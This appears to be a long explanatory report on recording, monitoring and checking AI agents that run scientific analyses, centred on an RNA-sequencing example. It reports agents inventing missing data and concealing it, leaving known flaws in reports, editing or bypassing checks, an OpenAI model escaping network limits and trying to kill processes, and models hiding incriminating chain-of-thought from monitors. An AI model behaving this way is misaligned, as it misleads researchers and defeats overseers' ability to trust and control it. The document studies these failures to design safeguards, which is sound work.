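*Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) describes RO-Crate, a way to package research files with a description that software can read. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) defines an extension for recording workflow runs, which has three versions. A Process Run Crate describes the use of one or more tools and suits steps that an agent improvises. A Workflow Run Crate describes a run of a predefined workflow, and a Provenance Run Crate adds the details of each step. If the agent launches a Nextflow pipeline for alignment and counting, the laboratory could use a Provenance Run Crate for the pipeline and a Process Run Crate for the rest.

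A BioCompute Object is a structured description of one bioinformatic analysis, including its inputs, execution environment, error handling and outputs. It works well for sharing a finished method with another laboratory, but it may not include attempts that the agent abandoned.

Workflow managers also keep their own records. According to Pham and Hy, Nextflow records provenance for predefined pipelines. Galaxy keeps a history of the tools a user has run and the settings used. These records cover only what happens inside the workflow manager. If an agent launches a pipeline twice with different thresholds, the workflow manager records both runs but not why the agent launched the second.

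*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV to represent prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs, so the record links the model to the rest of the analysis. Its software wraps the connection to the model and saves each prompt and response. It also saves a tool's inputs and outputs if the developer has put a marker in the tool's code, so it can miss a tool whose developer forgot the marker. In the RNA analysis, an overseer who discovered swapped labels could trace them forwards to every affected table, or trace a strange gene list back to the prompt and response that preceded it. The paper reports only a preliminary test, on a workflow that simulates the control of a metal 3D printer.

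Ang and colleagues designed THREAD-Bio to connect such records to decisions and biological claims. Its ten sections cover the biological question, data and references, the agent, its instructions and decision rights, tool execution, analytical checks, biological checks, human oversight, materials for reproduction, and ethics. They say it still needs independent testing, and suggest having several researchers apply it to the same systems to measure how far they agree and how long it takes.

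| Format | How it could represent the change to 10 percent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Two tests, each with its own gene list | Established standard |
| Workflow Run RO-Crate | Two tool runs, if the laboratory includes both | In use; Galaxy can export it |
| BioCompute Object | A setting of 0.10 in the final method | Established standard |
| Workflow manager's record | Two jobs with different settings | In everyday use |
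| PROV-AGENT | Two tests and the model call between them | Research software with a preliminary test |
| THREAD-Bio | A decision with its reason, evidence and approver | Untested proposal |

A laboratory can record its runs without waiting for THREAD-Bio to become a standard. It can use an established format for files and software, and keep decisions like entry 0147 in a simple table alongside. If it has only ordinary logs from past runs, it may still be able to recover some of the connections. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing a provenance graph from such logs.

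### Recorded tools compared with free code

Recording is easier when the agent works through a platform that already keeps a history, but the platform's tools might restrict what the agent can do. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) compared agents that used Galaxy with agents that wrote their own code. Four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) attempted 160 tasks three times under each condition, for 3,840 runs in total.

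| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

Averaged over all the tasks, the two conditions differ by about half a percentage point. The largest gap, on WorkflowBench, is about four of 120 runs. Those runs cover only ten tasks, which the Galaxy team took from its own collection of workflows. The results show no sign that using Galaxy lowers accuracy on short problems with known answers. The tests didn't include long studies like those in BixBench3, and the team plans to test harder tasks.

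In roughly 30 to 40 percent of tasks, the agents wrote their own small tools within Galaxy when the existing ones weren't enough. A laboratory that allowed only ready-made tools might therefore get worse results.

Different agents often reached the same answer with different tools, so the answer alone wouldn't reveal the method. Qiu and colleagues find Galaxy's interface very useful for seeing what an agent did, but they belong to the Galaxy project and did not measure whether reviewers found more errors with it. The accuracy results for the RNA analysis are still a good reason to run standard steps in Galaxy or another workflow manager and use free-form code only for steps that need it.

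### Volume, personal data and access

Recording each action takes little time. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. For a run of 695 actions, that is about six seconds.

The text of a run takes up little space. If each of 695 turns returned 5,000 characters, the whole record would be about 3.5 MB, while the alignment files for twelve samples could take up tens of gigabytes. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* describes a sensible arrangement in which large files stay in the project's storage and the log records only their identities and connections. A laboratory can later delete the alignments if it keeps the raw reads, code and software environment needed to regenerate them.

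Reading takes far more effort, because 3.5 million characters is roughly 600,000 words. Ang and colleagues recommend event-based reporting, which summarizes routine operations and gives full details when the agent excludes a sample, replaces a reference genome or changes an important threshold. The laboratory should still store the complete log, since a seemingly routine operation may have caused an error. Fixed rules in the harness should select which events to report in full, because the agent could otherwise classify its own change of threshold as routine.

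Full outputs can contain personal data, for example when an error message prints a donor's row from a table. Removing that row from a hash-chained log would break the chain. A better design stores the output in a separate file and puts only its checksum in the log. The laboratory can then restrict or delete the file, and the log entry still shows that the event took place. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) cites a similar proposal that preserves an event's identity when access to its content is withheld.

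Checksums of short personal details aren't anonymous. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so anyone could calculate the checksum of each and find the match. Adding a long, secret random value to the detail before calculating the checksum prevents this.

The laboratory should decide before the run how long to keep each part of the record. The decisions, code and checksums remain useful for as long as anyone relies on the result. But an access agreement can require the laboratory to delete donors' data when the project ends, including any copies in logged outputs, which are easy to forget.

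Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. A laboratory with controlled data could publish the log entries and code after checking them for donors' details, and share the full outputs only with people approved to see the data. An approved reviewer could use the checksums to confirm that those outputs are the ones the harness recorded.

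## Monitoring a run in progress

A log lets a laboratory find out afterwards what went wrong, but a person or an automated monitor has to watch the run as it happens to stop the agent from building on an error. An average BixBench3 run takes 6.8 hours. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the median point at which the error entered was 18 percent of the way through. Catching an error immediately at that point in an average BixBench3 run would save about five and a half hours.

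A monitor is a program, model or person that watches a run and can raise an alarm or stop it. Each type detects different errors, so a long run usually needs all three.

### What programs, models and people notice

The monitor that needs the fewest resources is a set of automatic checks on the files at the end of each step. RADAgent's runtime, for example, counts the files in its input folder to work out how many outputs a step should produce. Guo and colleagues also set it to require that at least 90 percent of each sample's reads remain after trimming. For the RNA analysis, the harness should take the expected number of outputs from the plan, because counting the input files can't reveal a sample that never arrived.

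Automatic checks find only the problems that someone anticipated, and RADAgent's checks missed more than half of the planted faults. Automatic checks also can't assess why an agent did something. In the run that ended with 1,412 genes, for example, the final table was a valid file.

A second model can read the agent's tool calls as they accumulate and assess them together. In that run, removing outliers, changing a formula and repeating a test could each pass as routine, but the sequence shows an agent changing the analysis until it found something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the same argument about the company's own agents. After a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't covered, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and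 alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity, but it gives no rates. In one missed case, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out and had no effect. A laboratory would probably not call that attempt low severity if a sequence alignment had been running there for nine hours, so laboratories should tell their monitors which actions they consider serious.

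A reviewing model can't check anything missing from the record, and it may share the agent's misreadings. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), a perspective on AI agents in the Earth sciences, recommends using reviewers from different model families and basing their verdicts on rerun code and test results. It cites an experiment in which one persuasive agent made a group of agents less accurate and increased their agreement on wrong answers. It is therefore safer for the monitor to read the agent's actions without discussing them with the agent.

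A person may know things that nobody built into a check, such as that a body doesn't warm by 15 °C after a meal. But people usually follow a run through summaries and alarms, and a fluent summary can hide an error. One system that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe gives climate advice for a chosen location. For more than two years, it sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order, so its species lists were for the wrong places. When a deep-sea fish appeared in an answer about an inland garden, the language model wrote that the fish indicated that the sea was nearby. Casual reviews repeatedly missed the error, and someone found it only by inspecting the code.

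The harness should put a few numbers next to any summary the agent writes. After alignment, for example, it could show "12 of 12 samples; 81 to 88 percent of reads aligned; no changes to the plan."

### Signals and their harmless explanations

Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation, which affects how strongly the harness should respond.

| Signal | What may have gone wrong | Harmless explanation | Response |
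|---|---|---|---|
| The same command fails three times | The agent is stuck and has not found the cause | A server is briefly down | Block the command and ask for a diagnosis |
| The run ends before every planned file exists | The agent gave up or ran out of budget | It found a good reason to stop and reported it | Mark the run incomplete |
| The number of samples falls between steps | The agent lost or dropped a sample | A person approved the exclusion | Stop before the next step |
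| Analysis code generates random numbers | The agent is making up data | The plan includes a test on shuffled labels | Stop if the numbers enter a data file |
| The run contacts an unplanned address | It is fetching the wrong reference or sending data out | A package is checking for updates | Block the request and tell a person |
| The agent edits a check or its threshold | It is changing the test so that its results pass | The check has a bug | Stop the run and have a person look at the check |

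Retry loops deserve attention because they were more than twice as common among the lowest-scoring BixBench3 runs as among all runs. RADAgent's loop detector fired 14 times in the transcripts that Guo and colleagues examined, and its instruction to stop and summarize ended the loop in 12 cases. Eight of those 12 steps later succeeded and four failed. Ending a loop saves time, but someone may still have to find out why the command kept failing.

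The laboratory should store the checks and their thresholds where the agent can't write, so that an attempted edit fails and raises an alarm.

### Three checks for the RNA analysis

The thresholds below are starting points for the twelve samples, not established standards.

| When | What the harness measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| After alignment | The share of each sample's reads that match exactly one place in the genome | Below 70 percent, or more than 10 points below the median sample | Pause. The agent may look for contamination or a wrong genome, but only a person may exclude the sample |
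| After counting | The number of samples, and the number of genes with at least one read in each | Fewer than 12 samples, or a sample with less than 80 percent of the median number of genes | Repeat the count once from the same alignment, then stop if the shortfall remains |
| During the statistical test | The number of different settings tried, apart from runs labeled exploratory | More than the three in the plan (the main test and two alternatives) | Pause and show a person the settings first, then the results |

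The alignment check needs both a fixed limit and a comparison with the median. The comparison finds a single bad sample, but if the agent aligned all twelve samples to the mouse genome, they would all look equally poor and only the fixed limit would catch the error. RADAgent sets its limit for mapped reads at 95 percent, which would be too strict here because this check counts only unique matches, and RNA reads often match several places in the human genome.

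A laboratory can adjust the thresholds by running the checks on the finished analyses from its pilot. If a check would have stopped five sound analyses out of 20, it is probably too strict.

### Guards from the Earth sciences

Kuznetsov and colleagues published a catalogue of 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built. One of them, described in *CMIP-Forge* (2026), analyzes climate model output and has independent reviewer models audit its methods. The group added several of its automatic guards in response to behavior it had seen during development.

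The most serious problem was fabrication after a failed download. In one session, every route to the data failed, the last at a payment page, and the agent then invented the missing fields. In two of the systems, agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output. A program now checks the agent's code for this pattern before the code runs, and stops the run if it finds a match. This check has since been triggered in real use, although the catalogue doesn't report how often.

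Copying the rule directly would cause problems in the RNA analysis, because shuffling labels and some pathway tests require random numbers. A narrower rule would allow random numbers in those steps but stop the run if code wrote them into the count matrix or the sample sheet. The harness should also monitor the run closely after any failed download and require the agent to obtain the planned file or stop.

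Another guard detects agents that retrieve data without analyzing it. An agent running on a cheap model retrieved the same temperature field five times and calculated nothing from it. In one run, 35 percent of the tool calls were duplicates or identical failed retries. The system now fails any run in which an agent retrieves data three or more times without producing a statistic. A third guard checks references by comparing every DOI, the permanent identifier of a published paper, with the sources the agent retrieved. The system now does this because 7 of the 21 DOIs in one literature review had not appeared in any of the agent's search results.

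The catalogue also shows how a monitor can overlook a broken tool. After a software update disabled a literature search, every affected session reported that it had found no relevant documents. The logs contained 28 identical errors, but no alarm went off because the system had recorded the crash as an empty result. In the RNA analysis, an offline pathway database could similarly make it look as if the treatment affected no known pathway. The harness should record "search failed" and "search found nothing" as different results.

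Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from their catalogue, because it consists of incidents that someone happened to record. They also don't report how many sound runs the guards stopped or how many bad ones got through, so the catalogue is useful as a list of what can happen but not as a measure of how well the guards work.

### Brieflow-auto, an agent that operates a fixed pipeline

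Monitoring is easier when the steps are known in advance. Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues built Brieflow-auto, a harness in which Claude Code operates an established image-analysis pipeline (*Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, 2026). In an optical pooled screen, researchers alter different genes in different cells and photograph all the cells together. They also use the microscope to read a short genetic barcode inside each cell that identifies the altered gene. A screen produces terabytes of images and takes days to analyze.

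The researcher describes the experiment, answers questions about anything missing and approves the plan. The pipeline, Brieflow, has seven modules, and each goes through the same cycle. The agent first configures the module, tuning its settings on a sample of the images within ranges the developers set. A script then checks the settings, which takes seconds and can prevent hours of wasted computing. A monitor runs the jobs, and a final script compares the output's quality with fixed thresholds.

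The monitor fixes only a few known problems by itself. It adds memory when a job runs out, waits for a slow file system, and raises the limit on open files. Any other failure stops the run for review. The agent is not allowed to change the pipeline's code or the quality thresholds during a run. Di Bernardo and colleagues found that agents failed mainly because they lost track of the run's state. The researchers therefore wrote each check of that state, such as whether a module had finished, as a script instead of an instruction to the agent.

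They reran five screens that people had already analyzed by hand. A usable cell is one that the analysis confidently assigns to a single gene.

| Screen | Usable cells, by hand | Usable cells, Brieflow-auto | Change | Share of cells usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denali | 11.08 million | 11.51 million | +3.8% | 59.2% → 61.0% |
| Jebel | 1.43 million | 1.49 million | +4.4% | 52.8% → 51.3% |
| Kilimanjaro | 2.22 million | 2.74 million | +23.4% | 48.1% → 59.2% |
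| Mayon | 2.19 million | 3.04 million | +39.2% | 41.1% → 54.3% |
| Shasta | 6.76 million | 8.16 million | +20.6% | 49.2% → 59.1% |

All five runs finished, and nobody overrode a quality threshold. However, more usable cells don't guarantee correct assignments, because an agent that tunes its settings to assign more cells could also assign more of them to the wrong gene. In the two screens with the necessary records, the share of barcode reads that matched the expected list rose by 2.4 and 11.6 percentage points. This suggests the extra reads weren't just noise, although a read that matches a real barcode can still belong to a neighboring cell.

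The harness may not account for all of the gain either. The original analysts had set some cell sizes to round numbers, such as 15 and 45 pixels, while the agent used measured values of 13.97 and 42.14. An ordinary program that measured the cells might have achieved part of the same gain. Di Bernardo and colleagues say the work still lacks checks of precision across more paired runs, measurements of time, and tests that separate the effect of the harness from that of changes to the pipeline. In two screens, the agent asked the researcher about only 6 and 9 of 212 settings, but the records don't include how long the researcher spent supervising.

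The team then tried a drug screen from another laboratory, which used a microscope and a sequencing chemistry that Brieflow didn't support. When a module failed, the agent proposed a change to the shared code, and the pipeline's maintainers reviewed it, and sometimes had to adapt it, before anyone used it. All but one of the resulting changes are now part of Brieflow, and the other is under review.

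Of the 11 problems in the team's table, six raised no error message. In one, a report added up whole columns of wells on a plate instead of giving a figure for each well, and an audit of the quality reports caught it. A monitor that checked only for crashes would have missed all six. This was one screen on unfamiliar equipment, so the share of silent problems may be lower in routine use.

### Why most alarms can be false

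As with Luo and colleagues' reviewing model, most of a monitor's alarms can be false if serious faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 runs are seriously faulty, and a monitor catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones:

faulty runs flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

sound runs flagged: 190 × 0.10 = 19

The monitor raises 27 alarms, of which 8 (30 percent) are real, but it is still useful. If a review takes half an hour, checking the flagged runs takes 13.5 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 200. The monitor misses two faulty runs among the 173 it passes, so about 1 percent of those have serious faults, compared with 5 percent of all runs.

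People may stop taking the alarms seriously, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission prompts. Reducing false alarms does more to prevent this than catching more faults. If the monitor caught all 10 faulty runs but still flagged 10 percent of the sound ones, only 34 percent of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 8 but flagged just 2 percent of the sound runs, 68 percent would be real.

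Adding checks can make it more likely that a sound run is interrupted. If a check wrongly stops 1 percent of sound steps, it would interrupt 18 percent of sound runs with 20 independent steps (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep that figure below 10 percent, the check could wrongly stop only about one sound step in 200.

A second monitor could screen the alarms before they reach a person. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about eight alarms would remain, six of them real. But it would also dismiss one or two real alarms, so missed faults would rise from two to between three and four. The laboratory can avoid some of these misses by sending the most serious signals, such as an edit to a check, directly to a person.

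Published false-alarm rates for monitors of this kind are hard to find. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has been tuning them since to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no figures. A laboratory therefore has to count its own false alarms. It can estimate how many faults the monitor missed by having someone review a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

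### How far to rely on written reasoning

A monitor can read a thinking model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, along with its tool calls. In principle, this could expose a bad decision before the agent carries it out. For instance, if an agent writes that it is removing samples because the gene list is empty, the monitor has good reason to pause the run.

OpenAI's view of chain-of-thought monitoring became more cautious during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring because it makes hiding things from a monitor harder. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's documentation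 calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent. The study measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. It acknowledges that both are imperfect measures of monitorability.

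The findings about Astra come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This is encouraging, but the lower count is harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor.

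In an RNA analysis, an honest mistake is more likely than deliberate concealment, but the agent's written reasoning can still mislead a monitor. An agent that has misread the sample sheet will argue sensibly from the misreading, and the monitor may accept the argument. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a related result from a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A monitoring model missed 19 percent of another model's violations when it read only the actions, and 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning. The source doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor missed more with the reasoning, and both models belonged to the Astra family, so they may share blind spots. Exame adds that other researchers have found situations where reading the reasoning helped.

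A sensible rule is that the monitor can use the agent's written reasoning to raise an alarm but never to cancel one. If the agent drops a sample without approval, the alarm should stand even if its explanation is convincing. A laboratory can also test its monitor on recorded runs, with and without access to the reasoning, and keep whichever version finds more faults for the same number of false alarms.

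OpenAI says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, which check for signals inside the model, and adds reviewing models, automated investigation and people. A laboratory that uses a hosted model normally can't see inside it, so the tool calls and the files are its best evidence.

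### Stopping and resuming a run

A monitor can raise an alarm without stopping the run. When an OpenAI model got past its network restrictions in September, the company's monitor detected it and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. A laboratory should decide beforehand who can stop a run, and set the harness to keep the run paused if nobody answers an alarm.

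OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier and checks that the job is still authorized before the model produces more output. NDTV reports that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that this works even if the job ignores the instruction, but that the job's other processes may keep running.

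Much of the work in a bioinformatic analysis happens outside the model. If a laboratory cuts off the model while STAR is aligning reads on a cluster, STAR will keep running and write its files. To stop the run fully, the harness has to block new tool calls, freeze the container and cancel any cluster jobs the agent submitted. It should also revoke the run's credentials, since a script or a saved token could otherwise still reach the data. If the run may be sending data out, the harness should revoke the credentials first.

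Before anyone cleans up, the harness should then save the evidence, including the log, the agent's context, the working folder and a list of the processes that were running. Freezing a container halts its programs without erasing their memory, whereas deleting it can destroy the only copy of a file.

Partial outputs need a clear mark because they can look complete. A count matrix with eleven samples opens as easily as one with twelve, and an agent that finds it in the folder later may use it. The harness can move such files to a separate folder and write a short record of the stop:

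```
STOP RECORD (illustrative)

Run            rna-04, stopped 2026-10-19 15:04 UTC
Reason         counts.tsv has 11 samples; the plan has 12
Halted         Model access, container, two cluster jobs
Revoked        Dataset token and cluster login
Saved          Log to entry 0098, agent context, working folder
Partial        counts.tsv moved to partial/
Last verified  Alignment, 12 of 12 samples
Resume from    Counting, in a new session
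Approved by    (name and time)
```

When a run contains an error, the last verified step is the latest one the error could not have affected, which may be much earlier than the last completed step. If the agent swapped two treatment labels, the alignment and the counts are still valid, and the run can resume at the statistical test. If it used the wrong genome, it has to redo everything from the alignment onward.

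The agent should resume in a new session with new credentials, the plan and the verified files. This requires a record that makes sense without the earlier conversation. To provide one, Brieflow-auto saves each setting, its source, the agent's decisions and the completed stages alongside the analysis. Snakemake, which runs the underlying pipeline, can resume a failed job without repeating finished work.

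A laboratory can rehearse all of this during its pilot by stopping a run that is working correctly halfway through counting. The processes should end within about a minute, the old credentials should fail, and the resumed run should produce the same count matrix as an uninterrupted run.

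## Checking the results for invented data and concealed flaws

A run can finish without triggering a warning and still produce an unreliable report. The agent may have used undisclosed synthetic data, meaning data it made up and reported as real observations. It may also have noticed a serious flaw in its own work and kept the conclusion anyway. Both problems are hard to see in the report, so a reviewer has to check the files and log behind it.

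### Tasks that an agent cannot honestly complete

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when the honest response is to admit failure. It has 33 tasks from several sciences, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. In one, the agent must compare vibration readings from several machines, but the data file contains nine column headings and no readings. In a genomics task, the agent must call variants with specified versions of certain programs, and it fails if it substitutes another program and claims to have followed the instructions.

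Seven models attempted each task once, in a simple harness with tools for running code and editing files. The researchers graded the 231 runs against checklists they had written in advance and found explicit misconduct in 36 (15.6 percent). Another 43 runs involved no misconduct but used poor methods or left work incomplete, so 34.2 percent of all runs had some problem.

| Kind of misconduct | Runs with explicit misconduct | Runs with any problem |
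|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint, such as which program to use | 7 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Making up missing data | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Making up steps of a procedure | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 4 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| The other seven kinds together | 13 of 147 | 18 of 147 |

No model had a clean record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct once in 33 runs, and Kimi 2.5 Pro did so 12 times.

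Sonnet invented data in one case, when the vibration file was empty. It reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines, gave their average vibration, temperature and speed, and wrote a maintenance schedule. The script that generated the readings looked like ordinary data preparation. In another task, Qwen3.5 had no access key for the AI service it was supposed to use, so it invented the service's reply, including a message ID and usage statistics. A reviewer who checked only that the expected script and response file existed would have accepted both results.

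These rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat on the RNA analysis. There were only three tasks of each kind, and the researchers graded everything themselves without measuring how well they agreed. Their harness stopped any command after 60 seconds and blocked common ways of downloading software, which would hamper most genomic work. Newer models have also replaced several of the seven.

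An agent could honestly complete some of the tasks, although Yang and colleagues say that admitting failure is the only correct response in every case. For example, one task is to recommend whether to launch a product when some measurements favor it and others don't. Agents had no problems on the three tasks of that kind.

### What changes when an agent may stop

For their main results, Yang and colleagues used a prompt that left agents little room to be honest. They told the agents that nobody would answer questions and forbade them to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. To measure the effect of this pressure, the researchers reran the three missing-data tasks with and without it, running each model three times on each task under each condition.

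| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made up data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent made up data and did not say so | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, agents made up data almost as often as before but nearly always admitted it.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. One of the three tasks, an electricity forecast, came with a week of real readings, which was enough for a limited analysis. No agent made up data for that task under pressure. On the other two, six of the seven models made up data in every run under pressure. According to the paper's detailed results, GPT-5.2 did not make up data in any of its 18 runs, although the paper's abstract says all seven models did. An agent can therefore avoid inventing data even under a harsh prompt, and a laboratory can test for this when it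 chooses a model.

Some pressure probably remained in the milder condition. The researchers describe changing only the system prompt, so agents apparently still received an opening message telling them to work until the report was complete. The quitting tool also carried a note that quitting meant project failure. A prompt that made failure fully acceptable might lead agents to invent even less, but the experiment didn't test one.

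Given the same empty file under the same pressure in three runs, each of the six models that invented readings admitted it in at least one run and hid it in at least one other. A model's honesty in one run is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest in the next.

A laboratory can tell its agent that "not measured" is an acceptable result and that it won't be penalized for stopping. This should make concealment rarer, but someone still has to check for invented data, because an admission is easy to miss. The researchers found that agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

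### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested agents on complete research projects, mostly using newer models. They took 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyze the results, write a report and review it themselves. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Human experts read complete runs and listed 45 failure patterns, and an AI judge then checked all 800 runs for them.

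In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 percent), the judge found that the agent had identified a severe flaw during its self-review and delivered the report without fixing it, which was the most common pattern. In one run, an agent reported that a simple model had forecast a building's heating and cooling load 22.4 percent better than a neural network. But the network had learned so little that its forecasts were barely better than always predicting the average. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, yet opened the abstract with the 22.4 percent figure. It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison with about one line of code.

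The 82.5 percent figure is the share of runs in which this happened at least once, not the share of flaws that agents left unfixed. It also depends on the judge's labels. Fei and colleagues treat this group of patterns as less certain than the others, and they don't report how well the judge's labels matched experts' labels for this pattern. The judge found an average of 16 failure patterns per run, so its threshold for labeling a failure may have been low. But even if the true figure were half as high, a reviewer would have good reason to read the agent's self-review before its abstract.

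The team attributes these failures to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. That conclusion is premature, since no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code. A harness could, for example, reject a report until the agent has dealt with every flaw it recorded. The team suggests that such a rule could work but didn't test it.

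Invented results were much rarer and varied more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs for each of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. These rates aren't comparable with those from SciIntegrity-Bench, whose tasks often lacked the necessary data. One agent combining published studies of weight gain couldn't read a study's table because it was an image. It filled in the missing averages from an assumed baseline, then reported effect sizes with confidence intervals.

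Only 7.9 percent of the failures the judge recorded were crashes or other engineering faults, so an ordinary error alarm would have caught very few. In a project on predicting the time of day from gene expression, an agent's program gave the same answer for every sample and was right no more often than chance. The agent presented this as a discovery about how the method works, though its own version of the program was most likely broken.

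### A judge that reads the files

The evidence against an agent's claim is often in the run's own folder. One agent reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file from the same run lists 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the removal. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing the report.

Fei and colleagues gave their judge the code, logs, data files and report from each run. They used 50 runs that experts had labeled to compare this judge with a single call to Claude Opus 5 that received only the transcript.

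| | Failures found, out of those the experts found | Reported failures that the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One call on the transcript | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| Judge with access to the files | 80.7% | 85.4% |

They conclude that a judge needs access to the files. This is plausible, and Luo and colleagues' reviewing model also did better with logs and code. But their own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the judge also followed a detailed rubric, could run code, and had to redo any analysis that failed an automatic quality check. The judge still missed about one failure in five across the 50 runs, and it might do worse on new runs because the experts had used the same 50 to refine the list of patterns.

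### Accepting only numbers with a recorded source

A harness can also refuse any number that it can't connect to a source. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, built this rule into auto_research, a group of agents that analyzes X-ray observations of black holes. An agent can finish a task only by submitting a report, and a program called the validator checks every number in it. A number passes if it meets one of three conditions:

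- it appears in a recorded output of an approved tool, which the report cites
- it appears in the request that the agent received
- the report says where in a cited paper to find it

The validator doesn't accept numbers from shell commands, web pages or files the agent happened to read. It also rejects numbers from failed tool calls or runs on synthetic data, and anything calculated from them. If a number doesn't pass, the report goes back to the agent with the reason. Text extracted from PDF files is unreliable, so the validator doesn't look up numbers from papers, and a person has to check them.

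The rule would stop an agent from making up a gene count, but it only establishes where a number came from, so the number can still be wrong. A human-written routine in auto_research's trusted toolkit had been dropping the data from one of the telescope's three detector units until someone noticed, and every number affected by that bug would still have had a valid source.

A number can also come from the wrong part of an output. A validator that only searched for matching digits would miss this error, which would be a serious weakness in the RNA analysis. A table of 20,000 genes contains 20,000 changes in expression, most of which might lie between −3.00 and 3.00 on the log scale that DESeq2 uses. At two decimal places, that range has only 601 possible values, so almost any value an agent invented within it would match some gene. The laboratory's validator should therefore require the file,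 gene and column for each number and check the number against that one cell.

Zhou tested auto_research by having it reproduce 14 published measurements of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. With weaker models in the main roles, it recovered 12 of the 14 in each of three runs and reported the other two as not measured. In one run, an agent had calculated the missing two in a shell session, and the values reached the lead agent in another agent's report. The lead discarded them because the calculation had skipped a correction. The final report correctly left them out, but that isn't clear evidence that the validator works.

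### Planting defects to test the checks

The validator is reliable only if the tools whose outputs it accepts are reliable. When agents in auto_research write a new tool, automatic checks first run its tests twice and scan the text for phrases such as "made up" and "placeholder". A model from a different company then reviews the code. A person later decides whether to move the tool to the trusted part of the toolkit.

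Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit, one at a time, to measure how well these checks work. The experiment tested the checks on new tools but not the validator.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewing model | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
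| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, missing files and known gaps in the checks | 23 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **18** | **46** | **1** |

The automatic checks let 47 defects through, and the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped all but one of them. The automatic checks did well when a defect left an obvious sign, such as a failing test or a suspicious word, but they stopped none of the 15 wrong results that the tool's own tests missed.

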